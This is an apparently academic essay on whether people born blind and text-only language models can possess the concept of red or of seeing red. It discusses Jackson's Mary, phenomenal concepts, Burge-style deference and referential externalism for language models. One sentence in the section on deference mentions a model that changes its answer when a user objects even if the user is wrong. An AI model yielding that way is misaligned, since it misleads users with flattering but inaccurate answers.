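Text has a causal connection to color as well. Tomatoes are red, people see them and write about them, and training adjusts a language model to fit what people wrote. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can come to represent the world through text. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Other programs could tell from the model's internal activity alone whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the researchers altered the activity that represented a square, the model's predictions about the next move changed, which showed that the model was using this information.

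Color is a harder case than Othello because a complete list of moves determines what is on the board, while a sentence about a tomato only makes some colors more likely than others. Most text therefore fails Dretske's strict test, and whether it passes the looser one depends on what the information is supposed to be about. A banana described as green usually is green, so the phrase "green banana" carries information about that banana, but it is misleading about bananas in general.

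We should therefore distinguish general information, such as that red is close to orange, from information about whether a particular thing is red. Text is full of general information, and models learn much of it. The woman with the detector can get particular information whenever she likes, and if she doubts a reading, she can test the scarf again. A text-only model gets it only when someone types something like "my scarf is red", and it has no independent way to check. Text could still give the model this information more reliably. If an engineer connected a color sensor that typed its readings into the model's prompt, the model would track the colors of particular things roughly as well as the woman does.

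The problem about distance is more serious for a model, because it can learn about red only through text, whether in English, Russian or color codes. Training also rewarded the model for predicting words, so a critic could say that its internal states are about how people use the word "red". Goldstein and Levinstein reply to a similar worry by treating training as a selective process, somewhat like evolution, that can produce genuine representations. But states that match the colors of things would mostly have earned the same rewards as states that match what people write about colors. Causal-informational theories therefore don't clearly settle whether a text-only model without a sensor has color concepts.

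### Concepts made from perception

All these theories concern what determines the content of a concept. Concept empiricists also ask what concepts are made of. Lawrence Barsalou (1999) and Jesse Prinz (2004) argue that all human concepts have a sensory basis, even mathematical ones. According to Barsalou, when someone thinks about red, the brain partly re-creates the state it is in when seeing red.

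Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, calls this view strong concept empiricism and reports that few researchers have accepted it. A more modest view is that *some* concepts are partly sensory. Umeå University's *Thought and experience* describes one version, which holds that people can acquire concepts of simple sensory qualities, like red and pain, only through experience. Even critics of Locke's general theory often accept this narrower claim.

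The color code in sighted people's visual cortex fits the modest view, but brain scans can't show whether the nonvisual code they share with blind people is enough for a concept of red. Prinz's version of empiricism, which he combines with a causal theory of what concepts refer to, allows that it could be. On that theory, a concept made from the sound of a detector and the feel of tomatoes could in principle refer to red, though it would be made of different materials from a sighted person's concept.

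A text-only model has no perceptual materials, but Barsalou, as Chalmers notes, allows that AI systems might have non-sensory concepts. Barsalou's theory is about how human minds work and does not settle what is possible for other kinds of system.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a more direct challenge to AI, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would go from one definition to another without ever finding out what any of them is about. Harnad concluded that at least some of a system's symbols must be connected to the world through the senses. For "red", as Chalmers puts it, this means a connection to seeing red.

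Patel and Pavlick's rotated color spaces show why knowing the relations between color words might not be enough to have color concepts. Rotation leaves these relations unchanged, so they alone can't determine which color "red" refers to. Adding that tomatoes are red helps only if something determines what "tomatoes" refers to.

Harnad doesn't require a separate sensory connection for every symbol. Someone who already knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from the description "a striped horse". A blind person has connected thousands of symbols to the world by touch, hearing, taste and smell, so she can form the concept of a property that ripe tomatoes share with blood and that sighted people detect with their eyes. Locke would say that this is not the simple idea of red, but it is still connected to real tomatoes she has held. A text-only model has no grounded symbols,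 so by Harnad's standard it has none to combine into new ones.

### A thinker without senses

Chalmers rejects the assumption that thinking requires having senses, or having once had them. He imagines a pure thinker, which has never had any senses or even mental imagery. It might start with arithmetic and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man created fully grown and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm his own existence. Chalmers's pure thinker is more extreme, because the floating man has senses but can't use them.

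Chalmers argues that a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has no senses, is conceivable and therefore possible, unless something blocks that inference. He considers whether all concepts might be sensory, or whether all thought might depend on relations to the environment or on bodily action. He finds it plausible that each is true of some thought, but not of all thought. Philosophers who distrust arguments from conceivability will find this less convincing, and Chalmers describes his case as a brisk overview. He claims to have shown only that a lack of senses doesn't prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think.

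He thinks a pure thinker would be limited on some subjects, including color. It could have concepts of number, cause, truth and its own thoughts, and it could think of colors as properties with a certain mathematical structure, but it could not fully have the concept of red. Like Mary, a scientist in a famous thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about color but has never seen any, it would understand red only incompletely. It could get that partial understanding from the mathematical structure or by relying on other people's use of the word.

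A thinker without senses could think about more things if it had language. Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker/talker" that takes in and produces language but has no other senses, which is closer to a language model's situation. People's use of the name "Obama" goes back to Obama himself, so a being that learns the name from them can think about him. By the same reasoning, a being that learns the word "red" from them can think about red, but Chalmers still denies that it would fully understand the concept.

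Chalmers calls this limit plausible but gives little argument for it. It fits his broader view that human concepts have two tiers, one that comes from acquaintance with experience and another from the role concepts play in thinking. A hyper-inferentialist like Simonelli would reply that the second tier is the whole meaning of "red". Chalmers is also unsure what counts as sensing. Text-only and multimodal models both process strings of numbers, and a powerful text-only model might do very well with an image converted into text. He is tentatively inclined to count that as a sort of sensing.

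A blind person is much better placed than a pure thinker to form an idea of seeing red, because she can base it on the sensory states she already has. A text-only model, if it could think at all, would have to get even the general idea of a sensory experience from descriptions.

The table applies each theory to people born blind and to text-only language models, and it treats seeing as a way of finding things out. Most of these philosophers wrote about red, so the verdicts on seeing and seeing red extend their views. The verdicts on models assume that a model can think and make claims.

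| Theory | Blind person: red | Blind person: seeing | Blind person: seeing red | Model: red | Model: seeing | Model: seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences between claims only | mostly | yes | mostly | mostly | yes | mostly |
| Inferences plus a step from perceiving | partly; yes with a detector | mostly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Peacocke's condition | no | open | probably not | no | open | probably not |
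| Causal-informational | yes, with a detector | yes | yes, if she tracks more than what people say | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Concept empiricism | a nonvisual concept at most | a nonvisual concept | a nonvisual concept at most | no human-style concept | no human-style concept | no human-style concept |
| Symbol grounding | indirectly | indirectly | indirectly at most | no | no | no |
| Chalmers | partly | mostly | partly | partly | partly | partly |

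## Is there a concept of red that only experience can give?

People who have seen red can usually remember or imagine how it looks, and people who have never seen it can't. Many philosophers conclude that experience gives sighted people a special concept of seeing red. Others think it gives them certain abilities, or familiarity with a color, but no concept that a blind person must lack. Much of the debate is about a fictional scientist called Mary.

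### Mary in the black-and-white room

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) imagines Mary, a vision scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes and use words like "red", including all the causes and effects of their brain states. One day she leaves the room or gets a color television. Jackson thinks it obvious that she will learn something about the world and about people's visual experience of it.

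Crane, in *The knowledge argument is an argument about knowledge*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. In the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
2. On leaving the room and seeing something red, she learns something new.
3. What she learns is a fact.
4. Therefore, not all facts are physical facts.

Jackson argued against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical. Whether a person who has never seen red lacks a concept is a different question, and the answer depends on what Mary gains at step 2.

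As Crane points out, Mary could just as well be blind and read her physics in braille. Philosophers used blind people to make similar points long before 1982. Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that a blind man can know the whole of physics, so whatever sighted people know and he doesn't is not part of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* describes a 1966 example from Paul Meehl of two people who know everything about the nervous system, one of them blind from birth. Meehl found it intuitive that the blind one would not know what red looks like.

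Fred, another of Jackson's characters, sees two colors where everyone else sees only red, and he sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups every time. He says the two colors look as different to him as yellow and blue. Sighted people could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still want to know what the extra color is like. But they can already think about that color without knowing what it looks like. They can guess which group Fred will put a tomato in, and wonder whether his children see the difference too. A blind person should likewise be able to think about red.

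In a survey that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, 82 percent of respondents shared Jackson's intuition that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. Their agreement is weak evidence that the intuition is right, because none of them has Mary's complete knowledge of vision. Daniel Stoljar has argued that we may not know the physical facts that would let her work out what seeing red is like.

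### A vision scientist without color vision

Knut Nordby resembled Mary more closely than most people do. He was a vision scientist who had no color vision because he saw only with his rods. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat*, he writes that red looks to him like a very dark grey, nearly black, and that blue and green look like middling greys.

As a child, Nordby memorized the colors of his clothes and things around him so that people would stop testing him for fun. He also learned rules, such as "very dark glass is usually cobalt blue." When he was about 14, he looked through a red plastic salad bowl and saw the pattern on a tablecloth turn nearly white. He hoped that a few colored filters would let him name any color for himself, but he never managed to get a set. The filters would have done roughly what the talking color detector does for a blind woman.

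Nordby had a thorough knowledge of the physics of color and of how color receptors work. Yet he writes that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". Art history taught him the meanings people have given to colors, but that didn't help either.

Nordby's account fits Jackson's intuition but doesn't prove it. He knew a great deal of color science, but far from all of it. He also never saw colors, so he couldn't compare them with what the science had led him to expect. And even if Mary could work out how red looks, someone whose visual system had never supported color vision might be unable to imagine it.

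### A new concept of a familiar state

Most physicalists accept that Mary learns something but deny that she discovers a nonphysical fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to a man named John who has forgotten that he is John. He knows that John is in Amsterdam but thinks he himself is in Venice. When he learns that he is in Amsterdam, he gains new knowledge, though many philosophers would say he already knew the same fact in another way.

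Mary could already describe the state people are in when they see red. According to this reply, seeing red gives her a phenomenal concept of that same state. Block (1995), in *Qualia*, says she then has a new way of knowing an old fact. Philosophers who favor this reply disagree about what a phenomenal concept is and why a person needs experience to get one.

Brian Loar proposed in 1990 that the concept of red gained from experience is a recognitional concept. Someone may recognize a bird's song whenever she hears it without knowing what bird it is or being able to describe the song. In the same way, a person who has seen red can recognize that kind of experience when she has it again, without relying on a description. People normally learn to recognize things by encountering them, which would explain why Mary lacks the concept. But the encounter may not be necessary. Paul Raymont cites evidence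 that a person can be able to recognize a type of visual experience without ever having had it.

Under Tye's definition in *A Theory of Phenomenal Concepts*, a phenomenal concept must have entered memory because the person had the relevant experience, barring miracles. It must also tend to call up images of the experience and enable the person to pick it out directly by introspection.

Tye gives the example of a neuroscientist who has never been able to feel pain. He has a device wired into his brain, and when he points it at someone whose brain is in the relevant state, it makes him think that person is in pain. His concept refers directly to pain, but it isn't a phenomenal concept because he doesn't know what pain is like. A blind woman could have a similar device that detects when people are seeing red. Her thoughts would then be about their mental states and not just about red objects,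 but by Tye's standard she would still lack the phenomenal concept.

David Papineau ties the concept even more closely to experience. He holds that a thought involving a phenomenal concept uses a version of the experience it is about, much as a sentence can refer to a word by containing it in quotation marks. In a passage quoted in *On imagism about phenomenal thought* (Sundström, 2011), Papineau says that we activate a "faint copy" of an experience when we think about it in imagination, and amplify it into a "vivid copy" when we introspect. On his view, someone who can neither see nor imagine red has no version of the experience to use in such a thought.

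Tye objects to a related proposal that the thought points to an image as a sample. The same image may be of something red, scarlet, dark red and colored, so it can't determine which of these the thought is about. Paying attention to one of them doesn't help, because the thinker would already need a concept of it to single it out. So something besides the image must help determine what the thought is about.

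On any of these accounts, a person born blind probably lacks the phenomenal concept of seeing red. But she has phenomenal concepts of pain and of hearing a trumpet, so she knows what sort of concept that is. She can also think about the same quality through its relations to other things, for example as the quality that sighted people's experiences usually have when they look at ripe tomatoes. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers distinguishes relational concepts like this one from a pure phenomenal concept, which picks out a quality by its intrinsic nature.

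A text-only model is in a worse position than a blind person, unless it has experiences of some kind. Tye argues that an automaton with no experiences couldn't even learn what a phenomenal concept is, because there is no definition of one that it could understand. If he is right, a model without experiences lacks all phenomenal concepts, not just the ones a blind person lacks.

### Thinking about red without picturing it

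According to Papineau, people can use a phenomenal concept of red only while experiencing red. Sundström calls this kind of view imagism. He counts visualizing as experiencing, so the claim is that we can have some thoughts about red only while seeing, hallucinating or picturing it. He argues that there is no good reason to believe this.

A thought that uses an image of red may still have the same content as one that doesn't. A person can think that 15 is the square root of 225 with great concentration or in passing, and it is the same thought either way. Sundström therefore uses a test based on the work of the philosopher Gottlob Frege. Under this test, two thoughts involve different concepts of a quality if a rational person could believe one and doubt the other, provided that the thoughts are otherwise the same.

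Suppose a man looks at a tomato and thinks that red is Aunt Brenda's favorite color. A moment later, with nothing red in view or in his imagination, he thinks it again. He knows immediately that he has thought about the same color twice, just as he would if he had thought twice about Detroit. He can't rationally believe the first thought and doubt the second, so by this test, we have no reason to say he used two concepts.

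Very specific shades are harder to keep in mind. Someone who sees a shade and then sees it again a minute later may not be sure that it is the same. She can then rationally believe something about the shade in front of her and doubt it about the one she remembers. Sundström replies that she could be equally unsure whether two thoughts, each formed while looking at the shade, were about the same shade. If this uncertainty proved that she used different concepts, she could never use the same concept of a specific shade in thoughts based on two different sightings, which imagists shouldn't want to say. The uncertainty also doesn't rule out using the same concept when she thinks back to a single sighting. Sundström himself once saw a deep red northern light, and he finds that he can still think about its color without picturing it.

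Sundström admits that he relies on introspection and assumes that other people think as he does. That assumption seems safe for an ordinary color like red. But his argument doesn't show that blind people have the concept. The man in the example has seen red, and Sundström suggests that both of his thoughts may draw on his knowledge of how red looks. A person could need experience to acquire the concept but not to use it. In that case, people born blind and text-only models would lack the concept because they have never seen red, and it wouldn't matter whether they picture red while thinking.

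### Abilities instead of information

In *What Experience Teaches*, the philosopher David Lewis (1988) denies that Mary learns a fact. He holds that knowing what an experience is like is the ability to remember, imagine and recognize it. On his view, Mary is like someone who has read everything about riding a bicycle and finally learns to ride one.

Lewis was willing to grant that experience may give Mary a new word in an inner language of thought, one she could not have acquired any other way. According to Sundström, he thought this would be no more significant than learning a Russian word for something she could already say in English. So if concepts are words in an inner language, Lewis can agree that Mary gains a concept that only experience can give, though he denies that it lets her think anything new.

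Loar objected that Mary can use her new knowledge in reasoning. In Block's version of the objection, Mary thinks that if this is what it is like to see red, then it is similar to what it is like to see orange. The first half of that thought seems capable of being true or false, which an ability can't be.

Earl Conee offered a counterexample to the idea that being able to imagine an experience is enough to know what it is like. A woman named Martha is very good at visualizing a shade midway between two others. Someone tells her that cherry red lies midway between burgundy red and fire red, both of which she has seen. She could now imagine cherry red, but until she does, she doesn't know what it is like to see it. The example is a stronger objection to Laurence Nemirow, who identified knowing what an experience is like with knowing how to imagine it, than to Lewis, who also required the ability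 to remember the experience, which Martha does not yet have.

Loar's objection is harder to answer, but it doesn't show that Mary's knowledge involves a special kind of concept. Crane accepts that she learns a fact and says she can express it with an ordinary demonstrative, as in "that is what red looks like". She could already think of things as "that" before she left the room, but she had never had a chance to apply it to the look of red. *Acquaintance and Phenomenal Concepts* goes further and treats Mary's new familiarity with a color as a kind of knowledge in itself, which doesn't require her to think anything. Tye later adopted a similar view.

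On Lewis's view, a person born blind lacks the abilities to remember, imagine and recognize the experience of seeing red, but she lacks no information about it, so she can grasp every fact about it. A text-only model also lacks these abilities, as far as anyone can tell, but on this view that wouldn't prevent it from having the concept of red. If it lacks the concept, there must be another reason, such as that it can't think or that its words aren't about anything.

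### Marianna and the four slides

Mary sees red and learns which color people call red at about the same time. In *What Mary Couldn't Know*, Nida-Rümelin (1995) separates these two events with a character, Marianna, who has also lived in a black-and-white house. Experimenters fill the house with artificial objects of every color. They don't tell her what the colors are called, and they keep her from seeing anything whose color she has heard about, such as the sky or a ripe tomato.

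Then they show her a blue, a red, a green and a yellow slide and ask which one has the color people see when they look at the sky. She has heard how beautiful the sky is on a summer day, and she finds the red slide especially beautiful, so she points to it.

People have told Marianna that the sky looks blue, and she still believes them. But when she imagines the sky as she thinks other people see it, she imagines it red. Nida-Rümelin says that Marianna believes nonphenomenally that the sky appears blue to them and phenomenally that it appears red. In ordinary life the two kinds of belief go together, so we don't need to distinguish them when we talk.

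Marianna has had the experience of red but can't connect it to the word, whereas Nordby could use the word correctly without ever having had the experience. A person born blind is like Nordby in this respect. She can believe that the sky looks blue to sighted people, but she can't make Marianna's mistake, because she has no experience of red to confuse with that of blue.

Marianna's mistake is also evidence that, by Sundström's test, she has two concepts of red, because she isn't irrational and would learn something if the experimenters told her that the color she picked is red. She had only one of these concepts before she saw any colors. Crane could reply that the new one is just the demonstrative "this color". But after the experimenters have put the slide away, Marianna can still wonder, from memory, whether the sky looks like that. If a demonstrative can draw on memory in this way, it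 does most of what a recognitional concept is supposed to do, and the disagreement with Loar is largely about words.

Nida-Rümelin thinks that people with nonphenomenal beliefs about red share the way they acquired those beliefs and the beliefs' place in a language community, but not a single concept of red. Some philosophers go further and argue that Mary could borrow even the concept of what red is like from other speakers before she leaves her room.

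### Could Mary have worked it out?

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. In his version of the story, the people who release her try to trick her with a blue banana. She isn't fooled, because she knows exactly how each color would affect her nervous system and can tell from her reactions that the banana is the wrong color.

Block calls this beside the point, because the question was whether Mary knows what it is like to see red, and Dennett has answered a question about which things are red. Block adds that if physicalism is true, the physical facts should be enough by themselves, however well Mary reasons. Even if she sees through the trick, she may be applying her old knowledge to an experience she is having for the first time. But Dennett also thinks that before she leaves the room, Mary could work out how colors look, and that claim does address the question. Most philosophers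 doubt it, and nobody knows enough about vision to test it.

Jackson eventually changed his mind as well, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he no longer accepts that Mary learns something new about how things are. As Crane explains Jackson's later view, Mary's experience represents a property that nothing has, much as a belief in fairies does, so it can't teach her anything about the world. Crane objects that Jackson would then have to treat pain as an illusion too, which is hard to believe.

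David Rosenthal offers a different reason to think no special concept is needed. He explains mental qualities by their places in a quality space, which researchers can map by testing which colors people can tell apart. On this account, the mental quality of seeing red is the one whose relations to the qualities of seeing orange, green and blue match red's relations to those colors. Mary could learn this in her room. Rosenthal also needs a concept that doesn't presuppose conscious experience, because he uses thoughts about seeing red to explain how such experience arises.

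Critics also accuse him of changing the subject from the quality itself to its relations with other qualities. A traditional way to make the point is to imagine that red things look to one person the way green things look to another, although both people judge the same colors to be similar. If that is possible, the relations don't determine the quality.

Human color space may not be symmetrical enough for such a swap to go unnoticed. Kawakita and colleagues matched most of their 93 colors between GPT-4 and people using only the distances between colors, which would have been impossible if many colors could trade places without changing those distances. Block answers that creatures much like us might have a more symmetrical color space, so an undetectable swap would still be conceivable.

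Marianna could have used such a map to work out which colors people call red. Four slides might not have been enough, but with 93 colored chips she could have compared how similar they looked and found the best match with the map. Someone who knows the relations between colors well enough can therefore tell which experience the word "red" goes with, once she has the experiences to compare. Rosenthal's critics say that until then she lacks part of the concept of seeing red, while he can say that she has the concept and lacks only the experience. The charge of changing the subject doesn't settle this, because it rests on the assumption that there is more to the concept than relations.

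If Rosenthal is right, blind people can have the concept of seeing red, but some will have a much more detailed version than others, since they differ so much in how well they know the color circle. A text-only model like GPT-3.5, which got only the broad layout of the colors right, might have a rough version of the concept, provided it can think and has some concept of a mental state.

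## Can a color concept be borrowed from people who see?

People born blind can probably borrow the concept of red from people who see, much as most of us borrow concepts of diseases from doctors and concepts of trees from botanists. Some philosophers argue that blind people can also borrow the concept of seeing red this way. Text-only models get their color words from people too, but it is doubtful that they also get the concepts. Even for blind people, borrowing may not provide what higher-order thought theory requires, because it determines which experience a thought is about but not how the thinker represents that experience.

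### Elms, beeches and arthritis

In the 1970s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He knew that both were trees, but he knew nothing that distinguished one from the other. Yet when he said there were elms in the park, he was talking about elms, and if the trees were beeches, he was wrong. Putnam explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labor. Some people in a community can tell elms from beeches, or gold from fool's gold, and everyone else can use the words with the same meaning by relying on those people's skill.

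Burge's patient, who believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, relies on doctors in the same way. Burge then imagines the patient with exactly the same body and history, but living among people who use "arthritis" more broadly, for a condition that can also affect the thigh. Philosophers sometimes call this condition tharthritis. There, he could be right to say that he has "arthritis" in his thigh, but he would be thinking about tharthritis, not arthritis. Nothing inside him is different, so what he thinks must depend partly on the people around him.

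An opponent could say that the real patient is also thinking about tharthritis, and has mistaken the meaning of an English word. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, reviews Burge's answers to this objection. If the opponent were right, the patient and his doctor would not really agree when they both say that he has arthritis in his ankles. And when the doctor corrects him about his thigh, the patient should reply that his belief was true and that the doctor is quibbling about a word. Instead, he accepts that he was wrong about his leg.

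Suppose a woman born blind says that the tomato in her hand is red, then accepts her sister's correction that it is still green. This is only weak evidence that she has the concept of red, because her mistake was about the tomato. A mistake about what red is would be closer to the patient's. One early-blind student's color rankings in Marmor's experiment showed almost no trace of the color circle. If a student like that thought red was closer to blue than to orange, and sighted friends corrected her, she would presumably say that she had been wrong about red, not that she had been right about some other property she called "red". By Burge's reasoning, she had the concept of red all along. Philosophers call this deferential possession, which means having a concept by relying on others who understand it better.

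Sighted people also defer to others about color. Ball points out that some of them call certain orange things red and take it back when other people object.

Gilbert Harman, whom Ball quotes, held that a person has the full concept of red only if seeing something red leads her immediately to think of it as red. A blind person therefore lacks the full concept. But Harman's condition applies only to the full concept, so she could still have thoughts about red, which is all that Burge's reasoning requires.

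### From red to seeing red

Ball argues that, by the same reasoning, Mary has the concept of seeing red before she leaves her black-and-white room. She can say that ripe tomatoes typically cause experiences of red, and that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C. Locke's blind man, by contrast, thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Mary talks to people who have seen red and accepts what they tell her about it. If relying on doctors is enough for the patient to have the concept of arthritis, relying on these people should be enough for Mary. In that case, no concept is available only to people who have had a certain experience. Michael Tye, who had earlier defended phenomenal concepts, gave nearly the same argument in 2009.

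The usual reply is that Mary has a thinner concept in her room and acquires the real one when she sees red. Ball answers it much as Burge answered his opponent. After her release, Mary could truthfully say, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." Ball thinks this makes sense only if she has one concept throughout. Also, if sighted people share any beliefs with Mary about seeing red, they must have the thin concept as well as the rich one, but they don't notice having two sets of thoughts. The reply also implies that Mary would acquire a huge number of new beliefs on leaving, including that seeing red is not a number, which she already knew.

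The remark about wondering is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mary might ask her question with one concept and answer it with another. A detective can wonder who broke into a house and later find out that it was a man she had never heard of. She then knows the answer to her question, although she could not have thought about that man when she asked it. Gaining many new beliefs at once is not so strange either, since anyone who learns what an axolotl is can immediately conclude that axolotls are not numbers.

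Bénédicte Veillet defended the two-concept view with the example of Annie, a novice astronomer who has a concept of the planet Hesperus. Someone tells Annie only that "Phosphorus" refers to Hesperus. She can now use the new name in conversation, but she seems to express with it the concept she already had. In the same way, Mary's use of a word doesn't prove that she has the concept sighted people express with it. Veillet also explains why sighted people don't notice having two concepts. Even if they have the thin one, they may never need it.

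Another objection is that words can't express the concept of how red looks, so Mary has nothing to borrow. Ball replies that anyone who has the concept can make up a word for it, such as "red-p", that other people can then learn. Ned Block similarly used the letter Q for the feel of a pain he was having. Ball argues that someone who had never felt pain could talk to Block and come to believe that Q is painful.

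A more serious problem is that deference has limits even in the arthritis case. Burge's patient is right about most aspects of his illness. If he thought arthritis was a kind of soup, we wouldn't say he had the concept, however willing he was to listen to his doctor. Some philosophers therefore accept deference for a sighted person who draws the line between seeing red and seeing orange in slightly the wrong place, but not for Mary. They say her only link to the experience is the phrase "seeing red", so she may be thinking only of whatever experience people call by that name. They point out that sighted people can sensibly wonder whether the experience they have in mind is the one others call "seeing red", but someone who knew only the phrase could not.

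Many blind people can think about the experience of seeing red without relying on the phrase "seeing red." A woman who knows the color circle can think of the experience that is similar to seeing orange and very different from seeing green, and wonder whether people call that "seeing red" or whether she has mislearned the word. Her concept includes more than the phrase, but whether it includes enough depends on what kind of ignorance hers resembles. Not knowing how red looks might be like not knowing that arthritis affects only joints, or like not knowing that arthritis is a disease. Burge's argument doesn't settle which, because it shows only that people can have a concept despite some mistakes and gaps.

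Ball also tries to show that Mary doesn't need other people. He imagines Lonely Mary, who worked out all her science alone. She knows that a certain brain state goes with some experience, though she has never been in that state, and she decides to use "Q" for what being in it is like. Alter, in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, replies that the concept she expresses with "Q" may not be the one at issue, even if it refers to the same experience. Someone could also refer to that experience as John's favorite without having the concept that sighted people have.

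### Having a concept and mastering it

Alter is willing to grant that Mary has the concept of seeing red while still in her room, but he thinks she hasn't mastered it. He compares two people who both know that water is H2O. Josie is an expert chemist, while Joe has heard of atoms and molecules but can't explain what they are. Joe has the concept of H2O but hasn't mastered it. Mastery comes in degrees, and even Josie may sometimes misapply a chemical concept or consult another expert.

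This lets Alter keep a role for experience without denying that people can borrow concepts. Mary can learn truths about seeing red from people she trusts, as Joe can learn chemistry from Josie, but she can't gain mastery just by being told things. Gabriel Rabin, whom Alter cites for a related reply, says that blind people can have the concept of an experience of red. He holds that a person has mastery only if she can recognize the experience when she has it, and he leaves open whether she must also be able to imagine it.

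Tye objected in advance that this can't explain why Mary seems to make a discovery when she sees red. He imagines telling a friend, the world's leading authority on elms, "That's an elm over there." They both know that it is an elm, although only the friend has mastered the concept. If Tye later became the leading authority and repeated the remark, he would be saying something he already knew. Alter answers with a case from Thomas Nagel, in which someone tells an ancient Greek philosopher that matter is energy. Suppose the philosopher has good reason to trust this source and later learns the physics behind the statement. Alter thinks it is natural to call this a discovery, even though the philosopher already knew that matter is energy.

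Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, points out that the Greek philosopher also learns a great deal of physics, whereas Mary, on Alter's account, learns no new facts. Without the new physics, it is hard to see what he would discover. Putnam already knew that elms are trees, so a botany class could not have led him to discover it.

Ball also doubts that mastery is a single thing. One pianist may play with great feeling but be unable to manage the hardest pieces, while another improvises brilliantly but can't read music. We learn little about either by hearing that they haven't mastered the piano. Mastering the concept of red likewise involves many kinds of knowledge and ability, and Ball agrees that Mary lacks some of them, such as the ability to imagine seeing red things. But he thinks we could equally say that someone who knows elms only by hearsay hasn't fully mastered the concept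 of an elm. If so, concepts of experience aren't the only ones that require experience for full mastery.

Ball's point about the piano is useful for describing real blind people, who differ a lot in what they know about color. A woman who can put the colors in order, explain why stop signs are red and predict when a white wall will look red lacks the ability to recognize or imagine the experience of seeing red. Someone with a poor grasp of the color circle lacks more. Saying that both have the concept without mastery hides this difference.

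Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "concept". Ball notes that Mark Crimmins anticipated Alter's position in 1989 by saying that a blind person can have the idea of red but not the concept. Crimmins used "idea" roughly as Alter uses "concept", and used "concept" for what Alter calls mastery. Both accept that a blind person can think about red but hold that she lacks something people usually get by seeing it.

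### Can a language model defer?

In 2024, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a language model's words may refer to things because of where the words came from. Ostertag (2025) sets out their argument in *Language Models and Externalism* in order to criticize it. Suppose your friend Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete and texts you the sentence. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. But it is still about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, so Luke's word must refer to him. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would not be referring to anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because his use of the name goes back, through other people's use of it, to Peano himself. A model's use of the name also goes back to Peano, through the people who wrote its training text.

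By the same reasoning, a model's use of "red" goes back to people who were looking at red things. Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion is cautious and concerns words, but it suggests how a text-only model might borrow the concept of red without having senses.

Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, thought that history was not enough and that someone who learns a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. If she likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't using it to refer to the emperor. A blind woman who asks her sister whether a scarf is red clearly has the right intention, because she wants to know about the color her sister calls "red". Mandelkern and Linzen consider it an open question whether models have such intentions. Some other philosophers, including Herman Cappelen, deny that reference requires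 any attitude of deference. If they are right, whether models have such intentions doesn't matter for reference.

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy deny that models can form intentions to refer, although a model may play a character who seems to have them. But they don't want to say that a model's words refer to nothing. If a model wrote a biography of Peano, we would want to be able to say which parts were false, and those parts would have to be false about someone. Baggio and Murphy therefore accept a limited version of the argument, for proper names and for words like "water". They think it fails for many other words, including adjectives such as "athletic" and "skillful", because the history of these words doesn't lead back to an object. "Red" is also an adjective, but it seems more like "water", since people can teach it by pointing to samples.

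Ostertag argues that a word's history can't settle what it refers to, even in favorable cases. The history of "water" leads back to H2O, but also to oxygen, which was present wherever H2O was. Something else must explain why "water" doesn't mean oxygen. Chemists' usage doesn't settle the matter either, even if everyone defers to them, because they don't always reserve the word for pure samples of H2O. What they count as water when they need a warm bath for a reaction differs from what they count as water in an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes.

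When people called something red because of how it looked, there was usually a red thing in front of them, and they were also having the experience of seeing red. The history of the word therefore leads back to both the color and the experience. For human speakers, "red" stands for the color and "seeing red" for the experience, and the obvious explanation is that they intend the words that way. A model that had only the history of the words, and no intentions of its own, would have nothing to separate the color from the experience.

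A model's words could refer to red without the model having borrowed the concept. Human writers may have already settled what the words refer to, with the model only passing them on. That would explain how a model's biography of Peano could contain false statements about him. But the name on a photocopied page also refers to Peano, and nobody thinks the photocopier has a concept of him.

To borrow a concept as Burge's patient does, a model would need to treat other people as better informed about the thing itself. Changing its answer when a user objects is not enough, especially if it changes its answer just as easily when the user is wrong. The work on reporting bias may illustrate the difference. Blind people seem to have relied on sighted people for information about animals, whereas several text-only models mostly reproduced how people talk. Large current models usually give the right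 colors, but that alone doesn't show that they are deferring to anyone. If a model could think and did defer, color would be no special obstacle, since Chalmers allows that a thinker can possess any concept by deferring to others, even the concept of two.

### Borrowed concepts in higher-order thoughts

Suppose a blind woman has borrowed the concept of seeing red, so that she can think about the same experience her sighted sister thinks about. Higher-order thought theory may require the concept to do more than refer to that experience. Berger and Brown write in *Rosenthal's Representationalism* that, on Rosenthal's theory, what an experience is like depends on how the higher-order thought represents the state it is about. Thinking "I see red" would therefore result in a different experience from thinking "I see crimson", even if both thoughts were about the same perception.

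So two people could think about the same state but represent it differently. The blind woman might think of seeing red as the state her sister is in when looking at a ripe tomato. That description picks out the right state, but it is hard to believe that thinking "I am in the state my sister is in" could make anything look red.

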